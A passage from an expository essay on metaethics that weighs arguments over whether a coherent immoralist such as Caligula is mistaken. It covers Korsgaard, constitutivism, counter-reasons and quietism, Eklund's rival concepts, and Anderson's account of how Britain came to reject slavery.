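If this is right, Caligula is inconsistent whenever he tortures someone. He relies on the value of humanity to make his own desires count, but treats his victim's humanity as worthless.

In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) doubts that people have to trace their reasons back to their humanity. A loving son may know that another upbringing would have made him a different man. But if someone suggests that he become a ruthless city trader and stop visiting his sick mother, he will ask for a reason that matters to a loving son, and there may not be one. He does not need to appeal to his humanity to explain why he visits her.

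Stern thinks another version of the argument works better. If nothing is valuable in itself, being a son or a doctor can matter to someone only because it gives her a life with reasons in it, and that matters only if she values herself as a rational agent. Stern acknowledges that this version requires rejecting realism. Korsgaard has since simplified her own argument. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says that valuing people means conferring value on the things they choose or take an interest in. On that account, someone who treats her own choices as worth pursuing already values herself.

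Suppose Caligula accepts that he must value his humanity. Gibbard asks how taking pride in being a reflective chooser would limit what someone chooses. That pride might give a person a reason to protect the power to reflect, but it would count against pain only when pain damaged that power. So Caligula could value his ability to choose and still choose torture.

The sixth step has to take Caligula from valuing his own humanity to valuing his victim's. Korsgaard accepts that consistency is not enough. Consistency can require Caligula to admit that the victim's pain is a reason *for the victim*, just as his own desires are reasons for him, but each then has his own reasons, and those reasons still conflict.

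Korsgaard tries to close the gap with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only its speaker could ever understand. She thinks that reasons, like meanings, can't be private. If someone says "Picture a yellow spot!", a listener who knows English can hardly help picturing one. Similarly, a tormentor can't hear his victim's words as mere noise when the victim asks how he would like the same treatment. Korsgaard thinks the victim has given him a reason to stop by asking.

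But understanding a reason is different from sharing it. John Skorupski, whom Stern quotes, points out that others can understand an egoist's reasons and even accept that they are good reasons for him. Such reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. Caligula understands his victim's plea and may enjoy hearing it.

### Cohen's Mafioso

In his published reply to Korsgaard's lectures, Cohen describes a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and does not believe in relieving suffering for its own sake. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to avoid it, he tells himself he couldn't live with himself if he did, as a decent person might when tempted to do wrong. Korsgaard holds that obligations come from the identities people can't betray without losing their sense of who they are. On this view, the Mafioso seems as strongly obliged to kill as the decent person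 is to refrain.

Cohen also doubted that obligation depends on identity in this way. As Downing explains on a philosophy blog, someone may think that something he does is both wrong and typical of him, in which case doing it again would hardly threaten his identity.

Korsgaard accepts that, in a sense, the Mafioso does have an obligation to follow his code. But she thinks that if he reflected far enough, he would discover a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. This answer depends on the argument from humanity, because otherwise nothing guarantees that further reflection would turn him against the code. Even if he came to value humanity, he might still put his Mafia family first. Brown makes a similar objection in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, and Korsgaard says in a note that more fundamental commitments do not always override others.

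Another strategy is to look for conflicts among the wrongdoer's own identities. Brown discusses the French philosopher Vincent Descombes's example of a Nazi who is also a university rector. The man thinks his duty in both roles is to serve the party, but a rector's job is to promote research and education, so he has misunderstood his role as rector. Brown replies that the man could clear up this confusion and still be a Nazi, by deciding that being a good Nazi matters more than being a good rector.

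In *The Mafioso Case*, Bagnoli (2009) argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection requires relating to other people as equals. The Mafioso may agree that he doesn't reflect this way. But his code ranks people by strength, so he will ask why proper reflection requires relating to them as equals.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raises a similar question for *constitutivists*, such as Korsgaard and Michael Smith, who try to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith rejects the account he gave thirty years earlier of how people can rationally criticise their most basic desires, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

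Suppose constitutivists proved that anyone who fails to respect others isn't an agent. Enoch imagines a sceptic who is happy to be a *shmagent* instead, a creature very like an agent but without the aims or commitments that make something an agent. Someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but that should trouble him only if he has a reason to play chess. The sceptic likewise asks what reason he has to be an agent.

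Constitutivists such as Luca Ferrero reply that people can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, considers the answer and makes a decision is already acting as one. Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something is not a reason to do it well. Someone who couldn't stop playing chess might still have no reason to care about checkmate.

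The constitutivists' reply is strongest when "agency" means only forming aims, weighing reasons and making plans. Caligula can't question the value of these activities without engaging in them. But he has no wish to give them up, and they don't seem to require him to respect his victims. If constitutivists include equal respect in their definition of agency, they can say that Caligula isn't an agent. But then he can do without agency in that sense and keep planning his tortures. To refute him, they need a kind of agency that he can't escape and that rules out torture.

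### Objectivity across standpoints

Hopster tries to preserve some moral objectivity without realism or Korsgaard's argument. He calls a moral judgement objective to the extent that it is *standpoint-invariant*, meaning that it follows from many different evaluative standpoints. If Louis says that no human being has reason to order bluefin tuna, he is claiming that this follows even from Laura's values, whether or not she has noticed. He may be able to show her this by correcting her factual mistakes or helping her imagine things differently.

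Objectivity of this kind comes in degrees, and Hopster thinks this matches how people ordinarily think about morality. He cites experiments in which researchers describe a disagreement and ask participants whether at least one side must be mistaken. Those who say yes are counted as treating the issue as objective. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but only 15 per cent of the answers treated it as objective. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60 and 85 per cent.

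The answers also depend on who is disagreeing. Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) found that people tend to think one side must be wrong when the judgements concern members of their own culture, but less so when they concern very different cultures or aliens. Khoo and Knobe found cases in which people say that two speakers disagree but deny that either must be mistaken.

Hopster infers that ordinary thought may not support the realist's claim that Caligula is mistaken, especially if Street is right that a coherent Caligula would resemble an alien. He notes that these researchers had not asked anyone about such a person, and people might answer differently about torture than about abortion. In any case, the experiments can show only what people believe about moral objectivity. They may help decide which theory fits common opinion, but not whether Caligula is mistaken.

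Standpoint-invariance could help Jane and Eric. If the claim that needless suffering is bad follows from both their outlooks, Jane may be able to show Eric that, by his own standards, he should object to some farming methods. Even a bystander with no opinion about meat could check whether her argument works. But the judgement that torture is wrong does not follow from Caligula's outlook. Hopster suggests that in the most extreme cases we should not regard coherent eccentrics as moral agents. This would preserve agreement about torture among moral agents, but only by excluding Caligula, and he could get agreement on his own values the same way, by excluding everyone who feels pity.

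### When both sides are coherent

Most real people have inconsistent values, so an appeal to coherence can often advance an argument with them. It is less clear which value an inconsistent person should give up. Street discusses someone who wants to eat a bowl of chilli and also wants a long, healthy life, but doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street says that her reasons follow from whichever judgement is more deeply hers, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. That sounds right in this case, but if a less coherent Caligula loves torture and occasionally feels sorry for a victim, the same rule implies that he should ignore his pity.

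When neither judgement is deeper, the rule gives no answer. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. Most people would say she has some reason to choose either. On Street's account, the two judgements cancel each other out, so it is hard to explain how she has a reason to choose anything.

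Ranking outlooks by their coherence would not help to condemn Caligula's. A man with a single overriding aim can easily be consistent. Someone who cares about honesty, kindness and fairness will often find that she can't fully respect all three. If greater coherence made values more correct, Caligula's might be more correct than hers.

If two outlooks are both fully coherent, coherence cannot favour either. Caligula may still be mistaken, because realists may be right that there are moral facts he doesn't recognise, but his mistake would not be an inconsistency. To argue that he should stop, a critic needs a premise that Caligula does not accept, such as that other people's suffering is a reason not to cause it.

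## A community that counts pain as a reason to act: is either side privileged?

Caligula's critics can at least tell him that he is wrong about what he has reason to do. David Enoch imagines a community whose members talk about "counter-reasons" instead of reasons. When they judge that there is a counter-reason to do something, they tend to do it, and they criticise people who don't, much as we do with reasons. But they find it obvious that if an action will hurt the person who does it, that is a counter-reason *for* doing it. If one of these pain-seekers held her hand over a candle and explained that she was doing it because it hurt, her neighbours would find the explanation sensible.

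McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, invents a similar rival to reasons, called "schmeasons". People have schmeason to do something just to the extent that it will increase the net suffering in the world. He compares the two standards to the rules of chess and those of an alternative game, "schmess". Nobody needs to ask which game has the correct rules, but most people think causing suffering is worse than playing a different game.

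In *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, Sepielli explains why such communities threaten the objectivity of ethics. Suppose that counter-reasons exist as well as reasons, that the two can conflict, and that nobody can show from outside both standards that reasons have more authority. Then each community responds to its own set of facts, and we don't respond to the normative facts any better than the pain-seekers do. Anyone who thinks ethics is objective has to reject at least one of these suppositions.

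### Scanlon's domains

Enoch argues against quietism, particularly T. M. Scanlon's version. The New York Review of Books illustrates Scanlon's view with a driver who has a reason to turn the wheel whether or not he turns it. Scanlon thinks it is confused to ask what in the world makes this true if the answer can't mention reasons.

Scanlon supports this with a general account of existence, in which statements belong to *domains*, such as mathematics, science and the study of reasons, each with its own standards. Mathematical reasoning settles whether there is a prime number between 20 and 25, without a search of the physical world. In the same way, reasoning about reasons settles what people have reason to do. A domain's own standards are not enough when its claims conflict with those of another domain, as stories about witches conflict with what science has found out about the physical world.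 He thinks claims about reasons don't conflict with science.

Enoch objects that counter-reasons pass the same test. The pain-seekers have standards for settling their questions, and they can accept all of physics. If that is enough to justify accepting reasons, it should also justify accepting counter-reasons. Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, add the example of magical elves in a part of the universe causally cut off from everything else. Careful, consistent talk about these elves would not conflict with science, but that is no reason to believe in them. Wodak (2016), in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, makes the related objection that quietism would allow people to create reasons "out of thin air".

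Scanlon, whom Sepielli quotes, answers that conclusions about counter-reasons conflict with ours "only insofar as they are interpreted as conclusions about reasons". If the pain-seekers are talking about reasons, the standards for reasons apply to their claims, and they are wrong about pain. Otherwise, they haven't contradicted anyone, just as someone who lists the legal moves in schmess hasn't contradicted a chess player.

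This keeps our claims about pain true. But the woman at the candle must still either move her hand or leave it there. If she has a reason to move it and a counter-reason to leave it, asking which claim is true won't help her decide, because both are. McPherson concludes that quietists still have to explain what distinguishes the correct standard from its rivals.

### Three kinds of relativism

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta uses relativism to show that we would need more than a theory that lets us correctly call the pain-seekers mistaken. He considers a utilitarian community, which judges actions by how much happiness they produce, and another that judges actions by God's commands. Relativists can disagree about whose moral code determines whether a judgement is true.

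Suppose Una, a utilitarian nurse, tells a dying man a comforting lie. Dan belongs to the other community, whose code forbids all lies. Una judges that her lie was not wrong, and Dan judges that it was. The relevant code could be that of the *actor*, who told the lie; the *judge*, who calls it wrong or not wrong; or the *evaluator*, who assesses whether a judgement is true.

| Whose code matters | What Una can truly say | What Dan can truly say |
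|---|---|---|
| The actor's | "My lie was not wrong, and Dan is mistaken." | "Una's lie was not wrong, and I was mistaken." |
| The judge's | "My lie was not wrong", but not "Dan is mistaken." | "Una's lie was wrong", but not "Una is mistaken." |
| The evaluator's | "My lie was not wrong, and Dan is mistaken." | "Una's lie was wrong, and Una is mistaken." |

If an act is judged by the actor's code, Una wins this argument because she told the lie and her code allows it. But if Dan had told the same lie, both could truly say he had acted wrongly. Neither code is better in general, and each applies to its own followers.

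If the judge's code determines whether a moral judgement is true, Una's and Dan's judgements are both true. This resembles the theory that Barros recommended for Caligula and his critics. Una can insist that her lie was not wrong, but when she asks whether Dan's judgement is true, she has to apply Dan's code, and by that code his judgement is true.

If the truth of a moral judgement depends on the evaluator's code, Una tests Dan's judgement by her own code and finds it false. Dan does the same with hers. Each can now correctly call the other mistaken, just as we wanted to be able to call the pain-seekers mistaken. But this theory doesn't favour either of them. A bystander who used neither code could report only that each is mistaken by the other's code.

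As Dasgupta points out, a symmetry can remain even when each side correctly calls the other mistaken. This also applies to people who reject relativism. A realist who argues only that the pain-seekers are wrong and we are right hasn't yet said anything that an evaluator relativist couldn't also say.

### Could the pain-seekers simply be wrong about reasons?

Sepielli is a quietist who thinks that ethics is objective and that the pain-seekers have false beliefs about reasons. He compares moral disputes to William James's example of two hikers who argue about whether a man who chases a squirrel around a tree also goes around the squirrel. The hikers may know exactly where the man and the squirrel went, so they have nothing left to discover about the world. Sepielli thinks many purely moral disputes are like this one, except that it matters ethically which side people take. He therefore thinks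 that we should answer the pain-seekers by thinking about pain, and that a theory of what reasons are made of would not help.

His argument depends on how *thin* a concept is. "Witty" is not completely thin, because someone who calls a remark the wittiest of the evening on the grounds that it was kind hasn't understood the word. A completely thin concept has no built-in connection of this sort with non-evaluative facts. To understand it, a person needs to know only how it relates to other evaluative concepts and to motives and feelings. The argument runs roughly as follows:

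1. "Counter-reason" is a real rival to "reason" only if it guides action in the same way. If it had a different job, it would be one more evaluative concept, like "good", and no threat to reasons.
2. If both concepts are completely thin, someone who grasps that job has fully understood them.
3. What such a concept applies to is then an ethical question, and good ethical reasoning shows that pain counts against an action.
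4. People therefore have counter-reason to avoid pain, just as they have reason to avoid it, and the pain-seekers are misapplying their own word.

Knowing a word's effect on motivation doesn't obviously help anyone find out what the word applies to, but Sepielli suggests working backwards from the effect. Suppose that someone who believes she ought to do something, all things considered, is always either motivated to do it or sorry that she isn't. She can ask what kind of reasoning would produce a conclusion with that effect. Reasoning that left out some of her concerns in advance might sometimes move her, but it wouldn't always settle what to do. So she has to weigh all her concerns as well as she can.

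The argument changes if "counter-reason" is not thin. Perhaps nobody counts as using the word unless she takes pain to favour an action. The two standards can then conflict, but Sepielli argues that reasons have more authority because the concept of a reason has less built into it. He compares a person who follows counter-reasons to a basketball player who looks for the best play. The player takes winning for granted, but she can sensibly ask whether she ought to make the best play if it would injure someone. Once she has decided what she ought to do, it would be odd to hold back because it isn't the best play. A person who follows counter-reasons likewise takes for granted that pain is worth having, and she can always ask whether it is.

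Sepielli concedes that quietists could not secure objectivity if both concepts had the same amount built in and there were no thinner ones. He finds that scenario implausible, because people could introduce a concept with nothing built in.

Dasgupta replies that the pain-seekers will say the same things about us just as legitimately. They can agree that "reason" and "counter-reason" have the same function. They can reason about ethics as carefully as they can, conclude that pain counts in favour of an action, and infer that we are misapplying "reason". Working backwards won't keep them from this conclusion, since each will weigh her own concerns, and one of those is to be in pain.

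A quietist may answer that the community's argument is less legitimate than ours because it depends on a false belief about pain. She would be entitled to say this if "legitimate" meant something like "justified", since Dasgupta would then be making an ethical claim that she rejects. So Dasgupta uses the word descriptively, to mean that the two arguments have the same form and rely on each side's own ethical beliefs at the same step, and that neither side has to make a mistake in logic or about any non-moral fact. Someone with no opinion about pain could check this.

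Sepielli can accept the description. He says that nothing non-ethical makes his claims about reasons and their authority true, and he isn't especially troubled by this. On his view, the pain-seekers' ability to copy the form of an argument doesn't make pain any better.

That seems a good reason for anyone, quietist or not, to avoid pain. It is less convincing as a defence of objectivity, because Una and Dan could also dismiss each other on ethical grounds when only the evaluator's code made either of them right. The quietist will add that pain would be bad whatever anyone thought about it, and the pain-seekers will claim in the same way that it would be worth having.

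### Do the two communities disagree?

Scanlon left open the possibility that the pain-seekers are not talking about reasons, in which case they and we may not disagree. The best-known argument that such communities do disagree is Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment that Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons directed against the realist Richard Boyd. Boyd thought that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, and many philosophers give a similar account of "water".

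*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes the two communities. On Earth, the property of maximising net happiness regulates the use of "good". On Moral Twin Earth, people apply "good" to options that they can will as a universal law. They disregard other options and resent anyone who takes them. The word plays the same part in people's decisions and feelings in both places. Suppose an Earthling says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling denies it. On Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties and could both be right. Horgan and Timmons find it clear that "good" refers to the same thing in both places and that the speakers therefore disagree.

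People react differently to a similar story about water. If the clear liquid in another planet's rivers turned out to be a different chemical, visitors from Earth would probably conclude that the locals meant something else by "water", not that they had false beliefs about H2O.

Horgan and Timmons's *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* replies to Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk the intuitions about Moral Twin Earth. Even if the intuitions are reliable, they don't favour either community. If the two communities contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, but it could be ours. The intuitions may come from a conflict between plans. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling who had to run a hospital together would quarrel about which patients to save, even if they knew their words referred to different properties.

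In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people disagree only when they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it. He is answering a critic who thinks his theory makes disagreement about abortion impossible. According to the critic, the theory implies that when Bob says abortion is wrong, he is only reporting what his own morality forbids, which Sally could hardly deny.

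Yudkowsky answers that Bob can be wrong about what his own morality forbids. Bob may have false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of, or may never have heard a moral argument that would change his mind. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing as a valid influence without realising that it still affects how he weighs his values. Sally can be wrong in similar ways. If their values are similar enough that both would reach the same answer after correcting every such mistake, they are asking the same question, and at least one of them is wrong about it now. Otherwise, both are wrong to think that they mean the same thing by "right".

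He gives the example of two machines, one that maximises paperclips and another that maximises pencils. They share no question, so they do different things without disagreeing. He advises against describing other human beings this way, because even a psychopath shares a moral question with other people if he would, when fully informed, take a pill that made him care about them.

We could apply a similar test to the pain-seekers. If a fully informed pain-seeker would take a pill that made her avoid pain, she is asking the same question as us and has been getting the answer wrong. If she would refuse the pill however much she learned, Yudkowsky's view implies that we have nothing to argue with her about. Jane and Eric can't easily apply the test to themselves, since neither knows what the other would value after correcting every mistake. Even if they had never been asking the same question,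 Jane would still want the farm closed and Eric would still want it open.

### Eklund's rival concepts

Matti Eklund thinks there is a problem even if nobody makes a mistake. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of his 2017 book, describes Bad Guy, whose community has a concept, *counter-ought*, that guides action exactly as *ought* does but applies to very different actions. If you tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something, he can correctly reply that he did what he counter-ought to have done. He can answer any further criticism by criticizing you in his own terms, also without error. Unlike Dan, he doesn't have to deny what you say.

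Eklund (2026) uses the example in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* to distinguish two kinds of realism. A *mere realist* believes that there are objective, mind-independent truths about what people ought to do, but she can also believe in such truths about what they counter-ought to do. An *ardent realist* also thinks that reality itself favours some actions over others, and so that *ought* is somehow privileged over *counter-ought*.

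She has trouble explaining what "privileged" means. If it means that *ought* is the concept people ought to use, Bad Guy can reply that *counter-ought* is the concept they counter-ought to use. If it means something purely descriptive, such as "the concept that most societies have used", it doesn't address her question, and Bad Guy can propose a different description. Drake explains that the question of whose concepts to use, which Eklund calls the Further Question, may be impossible to express, because people can ask it only with normative concepts that already belong to one side. Eklund suspects there may be no such question.

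An ardent realist could instead deny that Bad Guy's concept is possible by arguing that any two concepts with the same role must apply to the same actions. Sepielli reaches a similar conclusion about completely thin concepts, but he argues from ethics and declines to base the conclusion on a theory of meaning. Eklund points out that other factors matter in leading theories of reference, such as what causes people to use a word. He also finds it mysterious how a concept's role in motivating people could determine what it refers to.

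He also thinks the problem would remain in another form. A community's normative concepts might not correspond to ours one by one, and we could still wonder which whole system to use. This challenges the first step of Sepielli's argument, which says that a concept with a different role is no rival to "reason". A community might have nothing quite like the concept of a reason and still have its own way of deciding whether to put a hand in a flame.

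The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to derive a form of consequentialism from general features of moral judgements, for example that they prescribe actions and apply equally to all similar cases. Eklund answers that even if the derivation works, someone could ask why people should make judgements with those features rather than some other kind.

Expressivists have claimed to do better. Camil Golub argues that we can ignore a foreign concept unless it competes with ours. If it does compete, we can argue in the ordinary moral way that our claims are true and the other community's are false, and he thinks this amounts to showing that reality favours our use of "ought". Eklund asks why our claims would be the true ones. If that is just how the world is, or if it follows from the role of "ought", a realist can say the same, so expressivism adds nothing. If calling a moral claim true only expresses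 the same attitude again, it doesn't show what reality favours.

Expressivism may be more useful for explaining why a question seems to remain. Someone can know everything about what she ought to do and what she counter-ought to do, and still have to do one or the other. Eklund mentions a proposal on which she then has a decision to make, but no further fact to discover. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) also treats the problem as one about action. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had argued that Street's example of communities with different values doesn't show that both fail to express mind-independent truths, and that one community's words may pick out more natural properties. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* accepts this and agrees that realism of this sort is easy to establish, but denies that the underlying problem is about truth or reference. On this approach, the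 woman at the candle can decide to move her hand, and a pain-seeker can decide to leave hers where it is.

### Would robust realism break the symmetry?

Enoch and McPherson raise these examples to show that realists need more than quietism provides. *Robust realists* hold that normative facts are a substantial part of reality, and that moral reasoning can discover these facts but does not create them. Enoch's answer to the pain-seekers is that reasons exist and counter-reasons do not. If he is right, there is no normative symmetry, because the pain-seekers are wrong whenever they believe they have a counter-reason to do something.

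This could matter to the pain-seekers by their own standards. Members of Dan's community would have a problem if they learned that there was no God, and they could see it without becoming utilitarians. The pain-seekers might have a similar problem if they learned that there were no counter-reasons, but it is hard to see how they could learn this. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch argues that people are justified in believing in normative truths because they can't deliberate without them. The pain-seekers could likewise argue that they need counter-reasons for whatever they do instead of deliberating.

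Sepielli adds that Enoch would still have to explain why reasons matter more than other standards that certainly exist. For example, a football player ought to stop and help an injured opponent even if that means giving up a good play. Some plays are undeniably better than others, so the explanation can't be that there are no standards for good play.

McPherson might supply one. As Sepielli explains, McPherson suggests that reasons are more authoritative than schmeasons because only reasons correspond to a robustly normative, or *elite*, property. Metaphysicians call properties "elite" if they mark real divisions in nature. For example, being made of gold is more elite than being either made of gold or owned by someone called Bert. If being a reason were elite and being a schmeason were not, the two standards would differ in a way that didn't depend on what either community thought.

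Sepielli points out that schmeasons could turn out to correspond to the more elite property. This approach would then still make morality objective, but that morality would recommend causing as much suffering as possible. Hardly anyone who learned this would start hurting people. Most would decide that eliteness does not make a standard worth following. But then it is hard to see why the pain-seekers should respond differently if reasons turned out to be elite. They could agree that we had discovered something interesting about the property we call being a reason, and still deny that anyone has a counter-reason to care about it.

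## People who changed sides on slavery: does the direction of moral change favour one view?

The pain-seekers are imaginary, so nobody can observe one changing her mind. Slavery provides real cases, because most societies once accepted it and almost nobody defends it now. Coliva thought people could treat the question of slavery as closed, but an ancient slaveholder might still complain that his opponents assumed what they set out to prove. The history of how people came to reject slavery might answer his complaint, if they did so by correcting mistakes that he could recognise as mistakes.

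Most people today think that their ancestors *learned* that slavery was wrong. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) asks how anyone could know this without assuming that current beliefs are right. One of her main cases is Britain, which abolished first its slave trade and then slavery in its colonies.

### How Britain changed its mind

In 1783 an English court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans into the sea. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, compared the case to one about horses. The same year, the House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the slave trade. Less than ten years later, as the historian Philip Morgan (2010) points out, the Commons voted overwhelmingly to abolish the trade, though it remained legal until 1807.

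Before the abolition campaign, few people in Britain thought slavery needed much defence. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, most people in earlier centuries saw slavery much as they saw poverty, as a misfortune that nobody could abolish. The trade was also enormous. The American Historical Association estimates that it involved about 12,000 British voyages and more than three million captives, most of whom were taken to sugar colonies.

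When abolitionists attacked the slave trade, merchants and planters replied that the Bible permitted slavery, that the colonies would collapse without it, that France would take over any trade Britain gave up, and that West Indian slaves lived better than the English poor. They also argued that the trade trained sailors for the navy. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson used the crew lists of slave ships to show that a great many of those sailors died.

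HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and pictures of plantation life spread across the country, while local groups sent petitions to Parliament and people of different classes and churches stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789. The French Revolution caused a conservative backlash that delayed the campaign, but it recovered in the nineteenth century.

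At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, stopped work, and some set fire to plantations. The authorities executed hundreds. Planters falsely blamed white Baptist missionaries for the rising and persecuted them. Haigh (2020) examines how news of the persecution drew British evangelicals into antislavery politics. Parliament abolished colonial slavery in 1833. Some of those evangelicals may have cared more about the persecution of the missionaries than about the executions, so not everyone who joined the cause had necessarily corrected a mistake about enslaved people.

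The new law did not fully break with slavery either. It paid the owners compensation, and EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that it also required former field slaves to work for them without pay for forty and a half hours a week until 1840. This "apprenticeship" ended early, in 1838.

### Anderson on the biases of power

Anderson thinks the defenders of slavery were biased in a way that power tends to produce. Slaveholders profited from the rules, could force other people to live by them, and seldom had to listen to complaints. In these conditions people easily mistake what suits them for what is right. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of her lecture on British abolition, says she opens with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was already devout when he was a captain,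 and he had no qualms about the work.

Anderson doubts that argument alone could have removed this bias. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, which slaveholders also accepted. A slaveholder could say that he would want a firm master if he were as incapable of governing himself as he believed his slaves to be. The abolitionist would deny that the slaves were incapable, but the Golden Rule could not settle that disagreement.

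Anderson thinks *contention* did more. She uses the term for the many ways people challenge rules that others have imposed on them, including lawsuits, strikes, boycotts, escape and revolt. Contention made it harder for the powerful to carry on as usual and gave them information. Her best example in the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) comes from the United States. Southern slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than the wage workers of the North. Yet slaves steadily escaped north, and there was no similar flow of free workers going south to be enslaved.

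Anderson compares contention to the precautions in a medical trial. Doctors who hope a drug will work tend to see improvement in patients who take it, so researchers keep both doctors and patients from knowing who took the drug. The result may still be wrong, but it deserves more trust than one reached without this precaution. Similarly, she thinks a moral conclusion deserves more trust if people reached it after the powerful had to answer to those they ruled.

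This suggests a way to break the symmetry. If people correct for a bias they can identify without taking sides, and one outlook then loses support while its rival gains it, that is some reason to favour the rival.

The test can also count against abolitionists. Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher, wanted women to have equal rights at once because denying them was an injustice. He said the same injustice was being done to slaves, yet proposed to free them over decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson sees bias in this difference. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, showed a similar bias. According to Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, he wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. Like Condorcet, he did not have to persuade any slaves that his timetable was fair.

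A society can also test a moral principle by living under it, which Anderson, following John Stuart Mill and John Dewey, calls an experiment in living. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats emancipation in Jamaica, Haiti and the United States as such experiments. One question was whether people would work without the threat of the whip. Many freed people in Jamaica did work, but on their own plots, growing food for themselves and for local markets. Sugar production fell, and planters declared the experiment a failure. It had failed if the aim was to export sugar, but not if the aim was to let people live by their own labour. The results can't show which aim is right, which is why Anderson gives so much weight to the freed people's own struggles over what free labour should mean.

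Anderson's account helps Jane less, because cattle cannot protest against their treatment. But her argument doesn't need contention by the victims to be the only way to correct a bias. If it were, nobody could correct a bias against animals, infants or people not yet born. Eric's family made its living from cattle, for example, and he can ask himself whether this has affected his judgement.

A popular movement can also be wrong. According to the University of Bath summary, Anderson accepts that social movements can be reactionary. A crowd demanding the expulsion of a minority, for example, is also challenging existing rules. The size of a movement therefore proves little, and it matters more whether the movement exposed facts that the powerful had been able to ignore.

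### Moves that people can defend in only one direction

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks we can sometimes rank two outlooks without a neutral standard, by examining how someone gets from one to the other. In one of his examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that people can't love someone they resent. Then he realises that people often do both, and his doubt disappears. He can trust his new opinion over his old one because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he would have to become confused again to go back.

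By this test, outlook B is better than outlook A if people who move from A to B can say that they resolved a contradiction, cleared up a confusion or noticed something they had overlooked, and people who move from B to A cannot. Some third outlook may be better than both. Opponents of slavery would fail the test if people who came to support slavery could point to errors they had corrected, while people who turned against it could point only to a change of friends.

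Alasdair MacIntyre proposes a test for whole traditions of thought, which he modelled partly on the history of science. Late medieval physicists had kept amending Aristotle's account of motion without making it work. Galileo's physics explained the motions that had troubled them, and also why their amendments had kept failing. On MacIntyre's account, one tradition defeats another when:

1. the losing tradition has a problem that it cannot solve, as its own members can see by their own standards;
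2. the winning tradition solves that problem;
3. the winning tradition also explains why the other got stuck; and
4. the losing tradition cannot do the same in return.

MacIntyre designed this test as a critic of modern liberal moral philosophy. He argued that this philosophy had got stuck, and that the tradition of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas could explain why.

Both tests seem to count against slaveholders who claimed that their slaves were content. Escapes were a problem for that claim by the slaveholders' own standards. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. Abolitionists could explain the escapes more simply. They could also explain why owners had misjudged how their slaves felt, since owners profited from slavery and slaves who complained risked a whipping.

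Planters also had an explanation for their opponents' mistake. They said abolitionists were sentimental people who had never seen the West Indies. This was probably a good reply to some abolitionists, but not to Equiano, Newton or James Ramsay, a clergyman who had lived on St Kitts and wrote against slavery after he came home.

A few people moved in the other direction. In 1740 the English preacher George Whitefield rebuked American slave owners for their cruelty. He later acquired slaves himself, partly to support the orphanage he had founded in Georgia, and he pressed for an end to the colony's ban on slavery, which lapsed in 1751. He could claim to have learned from experience, because the orphanage had struggled and he had come to believe that only slaves could farm in such heat. But that belief, even if true, did not answer his earlier criticism of cruelty. He had also never condemned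 slavery itself, so his views changed less than Newton's did.

The tests are weaker against a slaveholder who never claimed that his slaves were happy. Suppose he believed that God or nature had made some people to serve others, and that it did not matter whether they liked it. Escapes would not count as evidence against his view. Like the coherent Caligula, he has no contradiction to resolve unless he also holds a false belief about the people he enslaves. Many slaveholders did hold such beliefs, for instance that Africans could not learn to govern themselves.

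Jane and Eric could try Taylor's test on people who have changed sides about meat. Suppose a farmer stops eating meat after working in a slaughterhouse and seeing what he had never wanted to look at, while a vegetarian starts eating it because her new colleagues do. Only the farmer can name something he had overlooked. But if the vegetarian went back to meat because she realised she had been wrong about her health, she would also have corrected a mistake. Many people have moved each way for many reasons, so the test would probably not give a single answer about meat.

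### Did the abolitionists win the argument?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished histories that vindicate an outlook from histories that only explain how it became dominant. A history is *vindicatory* if it shows that people who held either the earlier or the later outlook had reason to see the change as an improvement. Histories of science can often show this, because supporters of a failed theory wanted to explain the same observations as their rivals did.

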